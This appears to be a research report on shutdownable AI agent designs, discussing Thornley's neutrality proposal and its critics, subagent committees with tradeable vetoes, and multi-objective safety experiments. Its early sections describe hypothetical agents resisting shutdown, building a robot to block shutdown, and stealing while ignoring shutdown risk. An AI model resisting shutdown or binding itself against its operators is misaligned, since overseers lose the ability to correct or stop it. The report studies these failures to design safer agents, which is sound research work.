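| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent will allow it, because by not resisting it makes one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Resisting almost always uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goal, so Thornley expects neutral agents to allow shutdown in nearly all situations.

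Thornley discusses two exceptions. The agent may block the button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it. It may also treat surviving an attempt to resist as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips if it survives. He argues that several independent ways of shutting the agent down would guard against accidents, and that an agent looking for evidence of its power would put very little effort into resisting.

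Neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent should give up money now to earn more later. Suppose the agent can earn $1 now or $3 at the next step, if it is still running. The subagent for early shutdown prefers the $1 because it would otherwise get nothing, while the subagent for late shutdown prefers the $3. Thornley found the same conflict in Wentworth and Lorell's design.

Thornley resolves it with a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities given each run length and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. He proves that this rule follows from Neutrality, transitivity, a weak form of the independence axiom, and a common scale for the utilities. The designer sets the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles, such as an even chance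 of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long one.

Neutrality+ therefore replaces the members' vetoes with a sum, which requires an exchange rate that vetoes make unnecessary. The rate has to be sensible for the agent to be useful. If early shutdown is very unlikely, the designer should make a dollar earned in a short run count for very little, or the agent will pass up good investments to protect itself against early shutdown.

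The stronger rule also concedes something to Wentworth because, as Thornley notes, it completes the agent's preferences over all the options the agent is likely to face in use. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore its own influence on when it shuts down. The finished agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect its shutdown time. This resembles the "do" assumption in Wentworth and Lorell's design, but a POST-agent doesn't care about affecting that time, even if it knows it could.

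### How the trade can return

A neutral agent may still make a version of the trade that worried Wentworth. Thornley calls this "managing the news", after a problem in a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent will have earned $2 by the time its operators might shut it down, and a coin toss affects what happens next. If the coin lands one way, the agent will run for one more step but earn nothing. If it lands the other way, the operators will probably shut the agent down, but if they don't, it will earn another $3.

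| | Runs on, earns nothing more | Early shutdown | Runs on, earns $3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Build a robot first | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Before the coin toss, the agent could build a robot that will prevent shutdown if the toss is profitable. If shutdown comes early, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, the robot raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns now follow a profitable step. If the robot is free, one subagent gains and the other loses nothing, so a neutral agent builds it.

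Thornley replies that the agent will have to pay to bind itself in this way. If the robot costs $1, not interfering scores 4.5 under Neutrality+ and building scores about 3.3. But the agent will still build the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects the agent to choose the cheapest method available, which will often be easy for people to notice. This protection is weaker when commitments are cheap, which is also when contracts between subagents work best.

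### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its influence on its shutdown time can be reckless. In Thornley's example, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if its operators let it continue, which they almost certainly won't if it steals. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it a dollar more whether it is shut down early or late. On average, though, stealing brings in $3 and honest work brings in $100.

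Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about not stealing and try again as often as necessary. That is reasonable when the first mistake is a small theft, but it doesn't help if the reckless action does permanent damage before anyone shuts the agent down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that POST-agency reduces performance too much. It compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will wish they had kept the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley anticipates this kind of comparison and answers that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This answer shows that the agent is consistent, but its operators may still want the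 longer run.

Thorstad's main example is a game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to play for longer. A POST-agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long game offers. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one yields 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins. With two equally likely lengths, its average is always at least half of what the best policy would collect, but with more lengths the fraction can be much smaller.

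Thornley's agents choose at random like this only when they can fix the length exactly, which he thinks will not happen outside training. *Towards shutdownable agents* finds that agents trained this way are also less likely to give something up to influence their shutdown time in unfamiliar settings. This is intended, but it also causes the lost performance, because the agent won't give anything up to keep running even when its operators want it to.

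### Preferences that depend on the request

Thorstad also questions whether shutdown is as hard to secure as Thornley's theorems suggest. In the setting of the first theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also dislike ignoring it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on the street but drops it when he asks. He accepts that this reasoning fails for an agent that cares little about what people want, but argues that anyone who expects catastrophe must defend the assumption that agents will care so little.

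Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, build the request into the agent's preferences. They show that the conflict between usefulness and shutdown returns if preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, because the utilities then add up. In their solution, the agent prefers to shut down when asked to shut down and to continue when asked to continue. They also give the instruction lexical priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying.

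Giving obedience lexical priority over the task would be like having a shutdown subagent that never accepts a trade allowing the agent to ignore an instruction. But lexical priority also prevents trades that almost anyone would approve. If the agent is unsure whether it will be able to obey, it will give up the whole value of its task to raise the chance of obeying by one in a billion. Nearly everything an agent does could affect that chance slightly, so the designer would have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. The task subagent could then trade within that limit.

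## How trade can let blocked harms back in, and rules that limit it

Once B can trade its veto, an action that harms B may go ahead if the others gain enough from it. Suppose A, B and C have a further option, H, invented for this report, with payoffs (20, −10, 1). B's loss of 10 represents a harm that the designer gave B a veto to prevent.

| How the committee decides | What happens | A | B | C |
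|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | B vetoes H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kaldor–Hicks test | H passes with a total of 11 | 20 | −10 | 1 |
| Set price of 10 | A pays B 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Side payment | B accepts 12 from A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Contract | H passes together with three actions like Q | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining without payments | H with probability 16/69, otherwise Q | 7/3 | 35/23 | 1 |

The last row shows averages. If the agent takes H with probability h and Q otherwise, A gets 23h − 3 and B gets 5 − 15h, and the product of their gains is largest when h is 16/69, or about 23%. This lottery uses H in place of P and raises B's average from 4/3 to about 1.52. If the members can also pay each other, the Nash solution takes H every time and gives each 11/3.

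Except under the Kaldor–Hicks test, B does at least as well by its own measure as it would under the default, though with the lottery this is true only on average. B's agreement can still be a poor guide to whether H does harm, although a designer who fully trusted B's payoffs and beliefs, and cared about nobody outside the committee, would have little reason to object.

### Payments that stop at the subagent

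Suppose B protects the privacy of a company's customers, and H sells one customer's medical records. B lifts its veto in exchange for 12 hours of computing time from A. The customer gets none of that time, and strangers now have her records. B may use the extra hours to look for security holes, which helps customers in general but doesn't restore her privacy. The contract has the same flaw if the three actions like Q improve other customers' privacy.

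The philosopher Debra Satz describes a similar weakness in some human markets. In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), she writes that agency can be weak when people trade on behalf of others, or when a trade affects people who take no part in it. She also objects to selling votes because individuals don't fully own their votes. B likewise holds its veto for somebody else.

One remedy is to offer the payment to the customer and let her decide. The agent then needs something she wants, such as money, and has to find her, explain the action and wait for an answer. If this reduces A's gain by the equivalent of 5 units each time, it blocks P, which offers A and B a joint gain of 4, but not H, which offers them 10. The burden of asking therefore eliminates small, mostly harmless trades before large harmful ones. The burden is also greater for actions that affect thousands of customers, any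 of whom might hold out for more money.

The designer can instead make the veto untradeable. Calabresi and Melamed call this an inalienability rule, under which the law forbids a sale even when both sides want it. An entitlement's protection can vary with the circumstances. For example, a man may sell his house to a neighbour, the government may take it for compensation, and the law may refuse to recognize a sale he makes while drunk. A designer could similarly let B sell its veto over ordinary costs but not over the disclosure of medical records.

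According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer thought that different spheres of society have their own moralities, and that buying and selling belongs only in some of them. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply that objections to what a sale symbolizes are unconvincing, because the symbolism varies between cultures. Their reply has little bearing on the sale of a subagent's veto, because even if the sale insults no one, the customer still loses her privacy without having agreed to it.

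If B can't trade its veto at all, the agent loses P as well as H, and the best remaining single action has a total of 3 instead of 5. A narrower ban keeps P but requires the designer to separate ordinary costs from harms to the customer. The task subagent then has a reason to describe any harms in its proposals as ordinary costs.

Banning payments isn't enough, because the contract and the lottery in the table allow H without any payment. To make the veto untradeable, the committee has to compare each action with the default separately and apply the veto to every possible result of a lottery. Doing so also rules out combining P and Q.

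Satz warns that bans can drive trade underground, as with the thriving black market in kidneys. Subagents that meet repeatedly could likewise trade tacitly despite a ban, with B letting H through today and expecting A to accept Q tomorrow. The designer can prevent this by having the agent calculate B's vote from the effects of the action itself, so that B cannot vote strategically.

### Losses that look too small

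B's utility function may also understate the harm. Suppose the designer forgot that disclosing medical records is permanent, so B counts a loss of 10 where the designer would have counted 100. Asking for B's consent doesn't help, because B makes the same mistake and accepts 12 units when the designer would have required more than 100. By the designer's standard, H lowers the total by 79.

Calabresi and Melamed discuss harms that nobody can price objectively, such as the distress people feel when someone sells a kidney or enters slavery. They argue that any price the state set would be arbitrary, so it must either ignore the harm or, if it judges the harm great enough, forbid the sale.

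Setting a price can also change how people see a rule. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* mentions a study of a day-care centre that introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late because they saw the fine as a price, which is how a subagent that maximizes utility treats every penalty.

Alternatively, the committee could cap losses by refusing any action that makes a member lose more than 5 units, whatever the member receives in return. B could still sell its agreement to action P, from which it loses 2 units, but not to action H. The cap has to apply to losses before compensation, because B has no net loss once A has given it 12 units.

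Under the cap, the Nash solution without payments returns to the lottery between P and Q. A's average falls by about 0.62 and B's by about 0.19, so by its own measure B would have preferred to accept the risk of H. The designer accepts these losses because B's measure may be wrong.

A could get around a cap on single actions by dividing H into five steps that each yield (4, −2, 0.2), since every step would be within the cap. The designer could cap each member's total losses instead, but the agent would soon reach that limit. If P and Q are equally common over a hundred decisions, the agent can take only two Ps and one Q, yielding a total of 13 instead of 400.

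Letting gains offset losses would allow many more actions, but it would also allow the steps of H, as long as the agent took enough Qs in between. One compromise is a daily allowance. With an allowance of 5, the five steps of H would take three days, which gives people time to notice and intervene. The delay protects them only if the first step doesn't do most of the damage.

Caps also depend on measuring losses accurately. If the true loss is ten times what B records, a cap of 5 allows true losses of up to 50. To avoid relying on B's utility function, a designer could cap things the agent can count, such as the number of records it discloses or files it deletes. But that would block some harmless actions, such as deleting thousands of temporary files, and still let the agent disclose a single very sensitive record.

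Nearly every action also has a tiny chance of causing a large loss, so a cap on the worst possible result would block almost everything, much as giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task would. But a cap on average losses allows the lottery that includes H. The designer has to choose a rule in between, such as one that ignores large losses only when their probability is below a fixed level.

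### Agreement for opposite reasons

Members may also approve an action because they disagree about what it will do. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, more modern neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Both groups support the bridge, but one must be wrong about its effects. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside body no reason to build it.

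Suppose an action leads to result c if some event happens and to result c′ otherwise. One person prefers c and thinks the event likely, while the other prefers c′ and thinks the event unlikely. Both then prefer this action to one with the results swapped. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people's beliefs differ at all and they rank at least one pair of results in opposite orders.

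Subagents that can pay each other can create these cases themselves. Suppose an action gives A, B and C payoffs of 4, −10 and 1, so it lowers the total by 5. A gains too little to compensate B with a guaranteed payment, but it can promise B 30 units if some unrelated event happens. A thinks the event has a 10% chance, so it expects to pay 3 and keep 1. B thinks the chance is 50%, so it expects to receive 15 and end up 5 ahead. All three approve, although the total will fall by 5 whether or not the event happens.

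When members share the same beliefs, side payments allow only actions that raise their total benefit, but this guarantee no longer holds when their beliefs differ. Plain vetoes can also let through an action that everyone approves only because their beliefs differ, but only if such an action happens to come up. Members with a currency can turn any disagreement about the future into a reason to approve a harmful action.

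The same thing can happen when a committee adopts a new voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups of voters, one for an amendment and one against it. Each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side, so each welcomes a two-thirds rule and expects to win under it. Subagents might likewise give up their vetoes because each expects to gain from the others' concessions.

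Suppose each member maximizes expected utility using its own probabilities, and the committee does the same and follows every unanimous preference. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts economists' proofs that any disagreement in beliefs then leads to dictatorship, and extends the difficulty to a more general class of preferences. Mongin observes that the proofs require the committee to respect at least one spurious agreement. A committee that may ignore such agreements can avoid the result.

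### Ruling out bets

To do that, a committee needs a way to recognize spurious agreements. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two deals. In one, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it will, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, so Ann bets that it will and Bill bets that it won't. The winner gets both dollars. Each expects to end up with about $1.33, but there are only two dollars to share.

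In the other deal, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because they would still want to go ahead if, for example, both thought the chance was 50%.

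Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler therefore add a condition to the Pareto test. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it, and there must be some single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold those probabilities. The deal between Agnes and Barry passes, because both would prefer it at any shared chance of success above one sixth. The oil bet fails, because no shared probability gives both Ann and Bill more than a dollar on average.

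The test also rejects the action with payoffs (4, −10, 1), because A gains only if the event has less than about a 13% chance, and B gains only if the chance is above one third. But H would pass with the same promise of 30 units, since A and B would both gain if they both gave the event a 50% chance. The test therefore blocks deals that depend on disagreement, but some other deals can still let a harm through.

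An agent can apply the test without knowing what its members believe. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a change fails the test exactly when there are weights for the affected members under which their weighted total payoff doesn't rise in any possible state. If the members share a currency, the agent can start with equal weights, since a deal that never raises their total payoff must be a bet.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires every member to prefer the change under each member's actual beliefs. This would stop A from using the promise to get B's agreement to H, because on A's beliefs B would lose 7. But A could still offer B a guaranteed 12.

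The stricter test also blocks useful agreements. The subagents' bet on the shutdown button would fail it, because each subagent is certain of something the other considers impossible. With the payoffs given earlier, the same contract passes the original test. Even the original test may be too strict for members that don't have precise probabilities. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (2021) argues that such members might reasonably make trades that shared uncertainty would justify but no single set of probabilities would.

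### Incomplete information and reserved judgment

Mongin also considered respecting a unanimous preference only when people agree about both the probabilities and the value of the results. He found that even this can go wrong if they have different information. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Both draw white, but neither sees the other's ball. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that each drew a white ball, so the number is two, which is even.

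*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a similar case with three horses. One person learns that the first horse can't run, and another learns that the second can't. Each gives the third horse a 50% chance of winning, although their combined information shows that it must win. An ordinary average of their probabilities is still 50%, but a geometric average gives the third horse a probability of 100%.

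In a committee, one safety member might know that a vehicle's main brake has failed while another knows that its backup brake has. Neither vetoes the journey, because each relies on the brake it hasn't checked. Members could prevent this by sharing what they know before they vote, though that would take time. In Mongin's example, the two people correct their answers as soon as they hear each other's. Subagents that sell their agreement may be less open, since information that makes an action look safer lowers the price they can ask.

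A member may also be unable to say whether an action is better than the default. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) ask what a group should conclude when its members withhold judgment. Each member considers a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well throughout the range.

In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the chance of the first state is between 20% and 80%. Neither can rule out benefiting from the reform on average, because it gives Ann an average of 10 if the chance is 80% and Bob an average of 10 if it is 20%. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even though their combined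 payoff from the reform is −40 in both states.

A committee that counts only definite objections would let the reform through. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, Ann and Bob would both veto it, because neither definitely prefers it. This rule is safer, but it lets an undecided member block any new action whose effects are uncertain. It would also stop many trades, because a member that can't tell how much an action might harm it can't say how much compensation would be enough.

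A group might refuse to call one option at least as good as another whenever all its members refuse. Kurata and Nakamura prove that such a group must let one member's tastes decide, unless everyone whose tastes count assigns the same single probability to each event. Sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough, because Ann and Bob can draw opposite conclusions from different parts of it.

The proposed solution is to follow these shared refusals only where the members want the same results. Suppose the reform would give both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann puts the chance of the first state between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. The reform is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 70%, so neither can endorse it. A group that used only Ann's highest figure, 80%, would endorse it. To prevent this, the group has to consider some weighted average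 for each combination of probabilities that its members find plausible.

In the companion paper *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) consider members that know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. They show that the group must likewise keep some weighted sum of every combination of utility functions its members find plausible. If every member thinks a utility function that makes H a disaster might be correct, the committee can't discard that function just because another would make H easy to approve. With more possibilities open, the committee can rank fewer actions, so it will fall back on the default more often.

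### Harm to people without a seat

Trade can also harm people whom no member represents. Suppose P would leave a bystander 9 units worse off. Under unanimity, B vetoes P for its own reasons, which happens to protect the bystander. If A gives B 4 units to accept P, P goes ahead. The members together gain 5 units, which is less than the bystander loses.

Vetoes often protect outsiders by accident in this way. The protection is unreliable, because an action that harms only outsiders would pass anyway. It also weakens as members find it easier to compensate one another, because objections made for unrelated reasons then stop fewer harmful actions.

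Calabresi and Melamed consider a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter, which would lower the value of his neighbours' land. The neighbours could pay him not to sell, but there are too many of them to organize a payment. The state could instead tax the sale by the expected damage. If the damage clearly exceeds what the polluter would gain, nobody would pay the tax, so forbidding such sales is simpler.

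An agent could use a similar tax. If it had to count the bystander's loss of 9, the members' gain of 5 wouldn't be enough to justify P. But if the designer estimated the loss at only 3, the agent would still take P. The tax keeps out harmful actions only if someone notices the people they affect and estimates their losses reasonably well.

The designer could also give outsiders a seat on the committee. Farzulla points out that a rule requiring everyone's consent makes it essential to identify correctly who has a stake. If someone with a stake is left out, a decision can appear to have everyone's consent when it doesn't.

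Extra seats also add vetoes, so fewer actions pass. And a member that represents bystanders can accept computing time in exchange for allowing harm to them, as B did with the customer's records. The designer therefore has to make that member's veto untradeable or find a way to pass the compensation on to the bystanders.

### When an untradeable veto does harm

All of these rules stop some beneficial trades. *Vote Markets* argues that the law should allow people to sell their votes, partly because both buyer and seller benefit. The same is true of vetoes. A rule that stops A from paying B to accept P is meant to protect B, but it makes both worse off, because B would rather have the payment.

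The person whom B represents may feel the same way. A patient might gladly let a research company have her records in return for cheaper treatment, and a veto that nobody can lift would prevent this. Calabresi and Melamed call such a ban paternalism if it assumes that others know better than she does what is good for her. The designer could avoid this by forbidding B to sell the veto but allowing the patient to waive it. That protects her choice but requires asking her each time.

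People sometimes have good reasons to limit their own choices. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. A subagent that can't give up its veto is similarly safe from momentary temptation, and other members gain nothing by threatening it into giving way. Satz adds that removing an option can benefit everyone. If healthy people can go without health insurance, costs rise for those who remain insured, which leads more people to drop their coverage.

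An untradeable veto can do the most damage when the default itself is harmful. Suppose a fire breaks out in a building that the agent manages, and the default is to do nothing. The fire would leave the members with (−30, 0, −30). Turning on the sprinklers would leave them with (−5, −2, −5), because the water would damage some equipment that B protects. B prefers the default, so it vetoes the sprinklers and the building burns. If B could trade its veto, A would transfer 3 units to it and still be 22 units better off than under the default.

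A cap on losses doesn't help if the committee measures losses against the default, because by that measure the default never causes any. The designer could stop B from blocking the sprinklers by making them the default whenever the fire alarm sounds, but this requires the designer to foresee the fire. In an unforeseen emergency, a trade between the members may be the only way to avoid a harmful default.

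## Experiments with vetoes, payments and trade-offs

The closest tests of vetoes and side payments are laboratory experiments on people, who can refuse an offer, hold out for a better one or sign a contract. Researchers have also built AI agents that trade off several objectives, and groups of AI agents that make contracts or vote.

### Payments between people

The Coase theorem predicts that people who can bargain freely will agree on the action with the largest total payoff, whoever has the right to decide. In *The Coase Theorem*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) tested this in the laboratory. In their two-person experiments, a coin toss gave one person, the controller, the right to choose among outcomes that paid the two people different amounts. The other person could offer the controller money for a different choice.

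The pairs usually chose the outcome with the largest total, as the theorem predicts. But many split the money equally, even when the controller could have earned more by refusing to deal. Suppose a controller can take 10 alone, and the pair can share 12 by cooperating. The controller should insist on at least 10, but would get only 6 from an equal split.

These even splits probably reflect ideas about fairness, and perhaps a feeling that winning a coin toss doesn't entitle anyone to more. A subagent that maximizes a utility function has no such ideas unless its designer includes them, so it would keep its 10. The experiment is therefore better evidence that side payments lead to the action with the largest total than evidence of how subagents would share the gains.

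### How often a veto causes failure

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg compared unanimity with majority rule among 48 students at the University of Oxford. Groups of three had to divide £20. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one to count. If that proposal had enough votes, the members received their shares. If it didn't, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under each rule, and everyone played 15 times, with new groups each time.

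In the standard theory of this game, the first proposal always passes, because the proposer can work out the smallest share each voter will accept. In the experiment, 13% of first-round proposals failed under majority rule and 30% under unanimity.

In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the comparison with 101 students and added groups of seven, who divided £50. This time each failed round halved the money. The table shows how many first-round proposals passed in the two experiments.

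| Group | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, failure costs 10% | 87% | 70% |
| Three people, failure costs 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Seven people, failure costs 50% | 75% | 67% |

More proposals failed under unanimity in all three comparisons. The evidence is weaker than the hundreds of proposals suggest, because students in the same session repeatedly met each other and the second experiment had only eight sessions. When Miller and Vanberg allowed for this, the effect of unanimity in that experiment was significant only at the 10% level.

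The failures were not very expensive. When each failure destroyed a tenth of the money, first-round failures would have cost an average of 3% of it under unanimity and 1.3% under majority rule. When each failure halved the money, the figures for groups of three were 13% and 6%. Subagents that exchange offers in milliseconds might lose much less, unless an emergency forces the agent to act at once.

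### Whether a veto makes people tougher

Unanimity requires more yes votes, so more proposals would fail even if people voted the same way under both rules. Buchanan and Tullock also expected people with a veto to hold out for more. The 2013 experiment supported this prediction. In theory, the least a voter should accept is about 30% of the money. Voters rejected 64% of offers at that level under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. They accepted about 90% of higher offers under either rule.

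Miller and Vanberg suggest that voters are more careful under majority rule because anyone who refuses may get nothing in the next round, while a voter with a veto can't be left out. They checked the 22 cases in which someone refused under unanimity and the group went on to a second round. The average refused offer was 28% of £20 (£5.60), and the average offer to the same people in the next round was 32% of the remaining £18 (£5.76). Refusing therefore raised the average offer by 16 pence and cost the group £2.

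The second experiment did not confirm that a veto makes people tougher. In groups of three, among voters who were offered something, but less than an equal share, 57% accepted under unanimity, where each voter had a veto, and 54% accepted under majority rule. In groups of seven, the figures were 75% and 51%. Proposals still failed more often in the larger groups, partly because proposers asked for more. Under unanimity, they demanded an average of 1.28 times an equal share in groups of seven and 1.07 times in groups of three.

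People also tended to object to the same proposals, so more of the other proposals passed. In groups of seven under unanimity, each voter accepted 91% of other people's proposals. If the six people voting on a proposal had decided independently, about 57% of proposals would have passed, but 67% did.

### Who gets what

Giving everyone a veto protected people's shares. In the 2013 experiment, almost every proposal under unanimity gave each person at least 30% of the money. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals in the last ten games gave one person nothing. Many students first proposed equal splits but learned that they needed only one other vote. In the second experiment, 45% of proposals in groups of seven under majority rule paid only four people.

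No proposal could make anyone pay money, so the experiments measured the drawbacks of a veto but not how well it protects people from actual losses. The students all wanted the same thing and could see how much of it there was, so they had nothing to exaggerate, whereas subagents that know only their own losses could exaggerate them.

A designer might give a veto only to the safety member. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which one person in each group of three could block any division that the majority approved. That person received a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree. If subagents bargain in the same way, a safety member with the only veto will be able to demand a lot in return for its agreement.

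Groups also talked for longer when everyone had to agree in an experiment reported in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*. They did so even though every second of discussion made the talks more likely to break down before anyone could make a proposal. After a breakdown, the members received fixed payoffs worth less in total than an agreement.

Delay can be worthwhile when the amount to be shared is likely to grow. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that majority rule can lead a group to settle too early in such cases. The members of today's majority may prefer a share now to the risk of being left out later. A veto can prevent this, but laboratory games in which the money only shrinks can't test for that advantage.

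### Sums, floors and rising prices

Experiments on AI agents with several objectives come closer to a committee inside one agent. The designer chooses a formula for how much of one objective the agent will give up for another, so the objectives don't vote or bargain.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, trained agents to complete a task without needlessly disturbing their surroundings. The agents learned by trial and error from two rewards, one for the task and one for their impact. The impact reward fell when an agent disturbed something and rose again if the agent undid the disturbance. A separate score, hidden from the agents, measured what the designer really wanted.

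Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, used four simple games based on that work. In one of them, Doors, the agent can reach a goal by going straight through some doors and leaving them open, by closing them behind it, or by taking a longer corridor. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every earlier move. The hidden score subtracts 10 for each door left open.

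| Plan | Task reward | Impact reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doors open | 45 | −1 | 25 |
| Close the doors | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Take the corridor | 41 | 0 | 41 |

A weighted sum with equal weights gives these plans totals of 44, 43 and 41. The agent leaves the doors open because the two moves it saves are worth more than the impact of 1. A weighted sum always allows full compensation, since a large enough gain for the task can make up for any impact.

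A thresholded lexicographic rule sets a floor for the impact reward. The agent rules out plans that fall below the floor, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest task reward. With a floor of −0.5, it closes the doors, and would do so even if leaving them open earned a task reward of a million. But the rule ignores any impact that keeps the impact reward above the floor.

Smith and colleagues wanted a compromise between the two. Their best rule, SFELLA, is concave, meaning that each further gain counts for less and each further loss counts for more. It replaces every positive reward x with ln(x + 1) and every negative reward x with 1 − e^(−x), then adds up the results. The three plans score about 2.1, 3.78 and 3.74, so the agent closes the doors.

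The next table shows how much the task reward would have to rise above 43 before the agent accepted losses of different sizes to the impact objective.

| Impact loss | Weighted sum | Floor of −0.5 | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | any gain is enough | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 | no gain is enough | 201 |
| 2 | 2 | no gain is enough | about 26,000 |

Under SFELLA, a large enough gain on one objective can always offset a loss on another, although the gain required soon becomes very large as the loss grows. ELA, another of Smith and colleagues' rules, uses 1 − e^(−x) for both gains and losses, so no gain can count for more than 1. If there are only two objectives and the default is worth 0 to both, the agent will never accept a loss above about 0.69. Each additional objective that gains can contribute up to 1, so if ten objectives gain, the largest acceptable loss rises to about 2.4. Adding members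 to a committee that used ELA would therefore gradually weaken the protection of each one.

Limiting how much gains can count also makes an agent less interested in large rewards. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an earlier rule, MORE, which makes the same choices as ELA. The agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink, and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold tile was worth 0.2, the SFELLA agents collected about 27 more units of gold than the MORE agents over the last 5,000 steps. When a visit was worth 1.6, they collected about 413 more, but had slightly less food and drink.

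### Results in the four games

Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 rounds of a game and then tested it for another 100. They repeated this 100 times for each rule. In the two bottle games, the agent has to deliver two bottles and may drop one if it carries both. It can pick up a dropped bottle if the bottle is unbreakable, but a breakable one is lost. In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest solution is to push the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. A slower solution is to push it aside.

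| Game | Weighted sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 25 | 43 | 43 |
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36 | 36 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Sokoban | −4 | 40 | 4.4 |

The table gives the average hidden scores after training. The weighted sum did well only with unbreakable bottles, where a mistake is easy to correct. SFELLA matched the threshold rule after training in only three games, although the paper's summary describes it as matching the rule without this qualification. In Sokoban, we would expect an average of 4.4 if only about one run in five ended with the box safely pushed aside.

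SFELLA did better while the agents were still learning. In the game with breakable bottles, its average score during training was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule and 1.5 for the weighted sum. Some of the agents with a threshold stopped making progress for a long time because they were still trying random moves, which made every way of finishing the task seem too likely to break a bottle. They recovered once they explored less. A safety subagent that vetoes every action with some chance of harm could paralyse a committee in a similar way.

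Smith and colleagues thought that SFELLA learned faster because it responds to small changes in both rewards. To test this, they rounded the agent's estimates more and more coarsely. When they rounded the impact estimates to the nearest 100, the average score with breakable bottles fell from 6.6 to 1.4, slightly below the threshold rule's.

### When the designer gets the scale wrong

Smith and colleagues also multiplied one of the rewards by a constant without adjusting the rules, as if the designer had misjudged the size of the gains or losses. The table shows the hidden scores after training, first in Doors and then in Sokoban.

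| Change | Weighted sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 and −4 | 43 and 40 | 43 and 4.4 |
| Task reward 100 times larger | 25 and −4 | 43 and 40 | 43 and 3.0 |
| Impact reward 10 times smaller | 25 and −4 | 25 and −4 | 43 and −4 |
| Impact reward 100 times larger | 43 and 40 | 43 and 40 | 43 and 40 |

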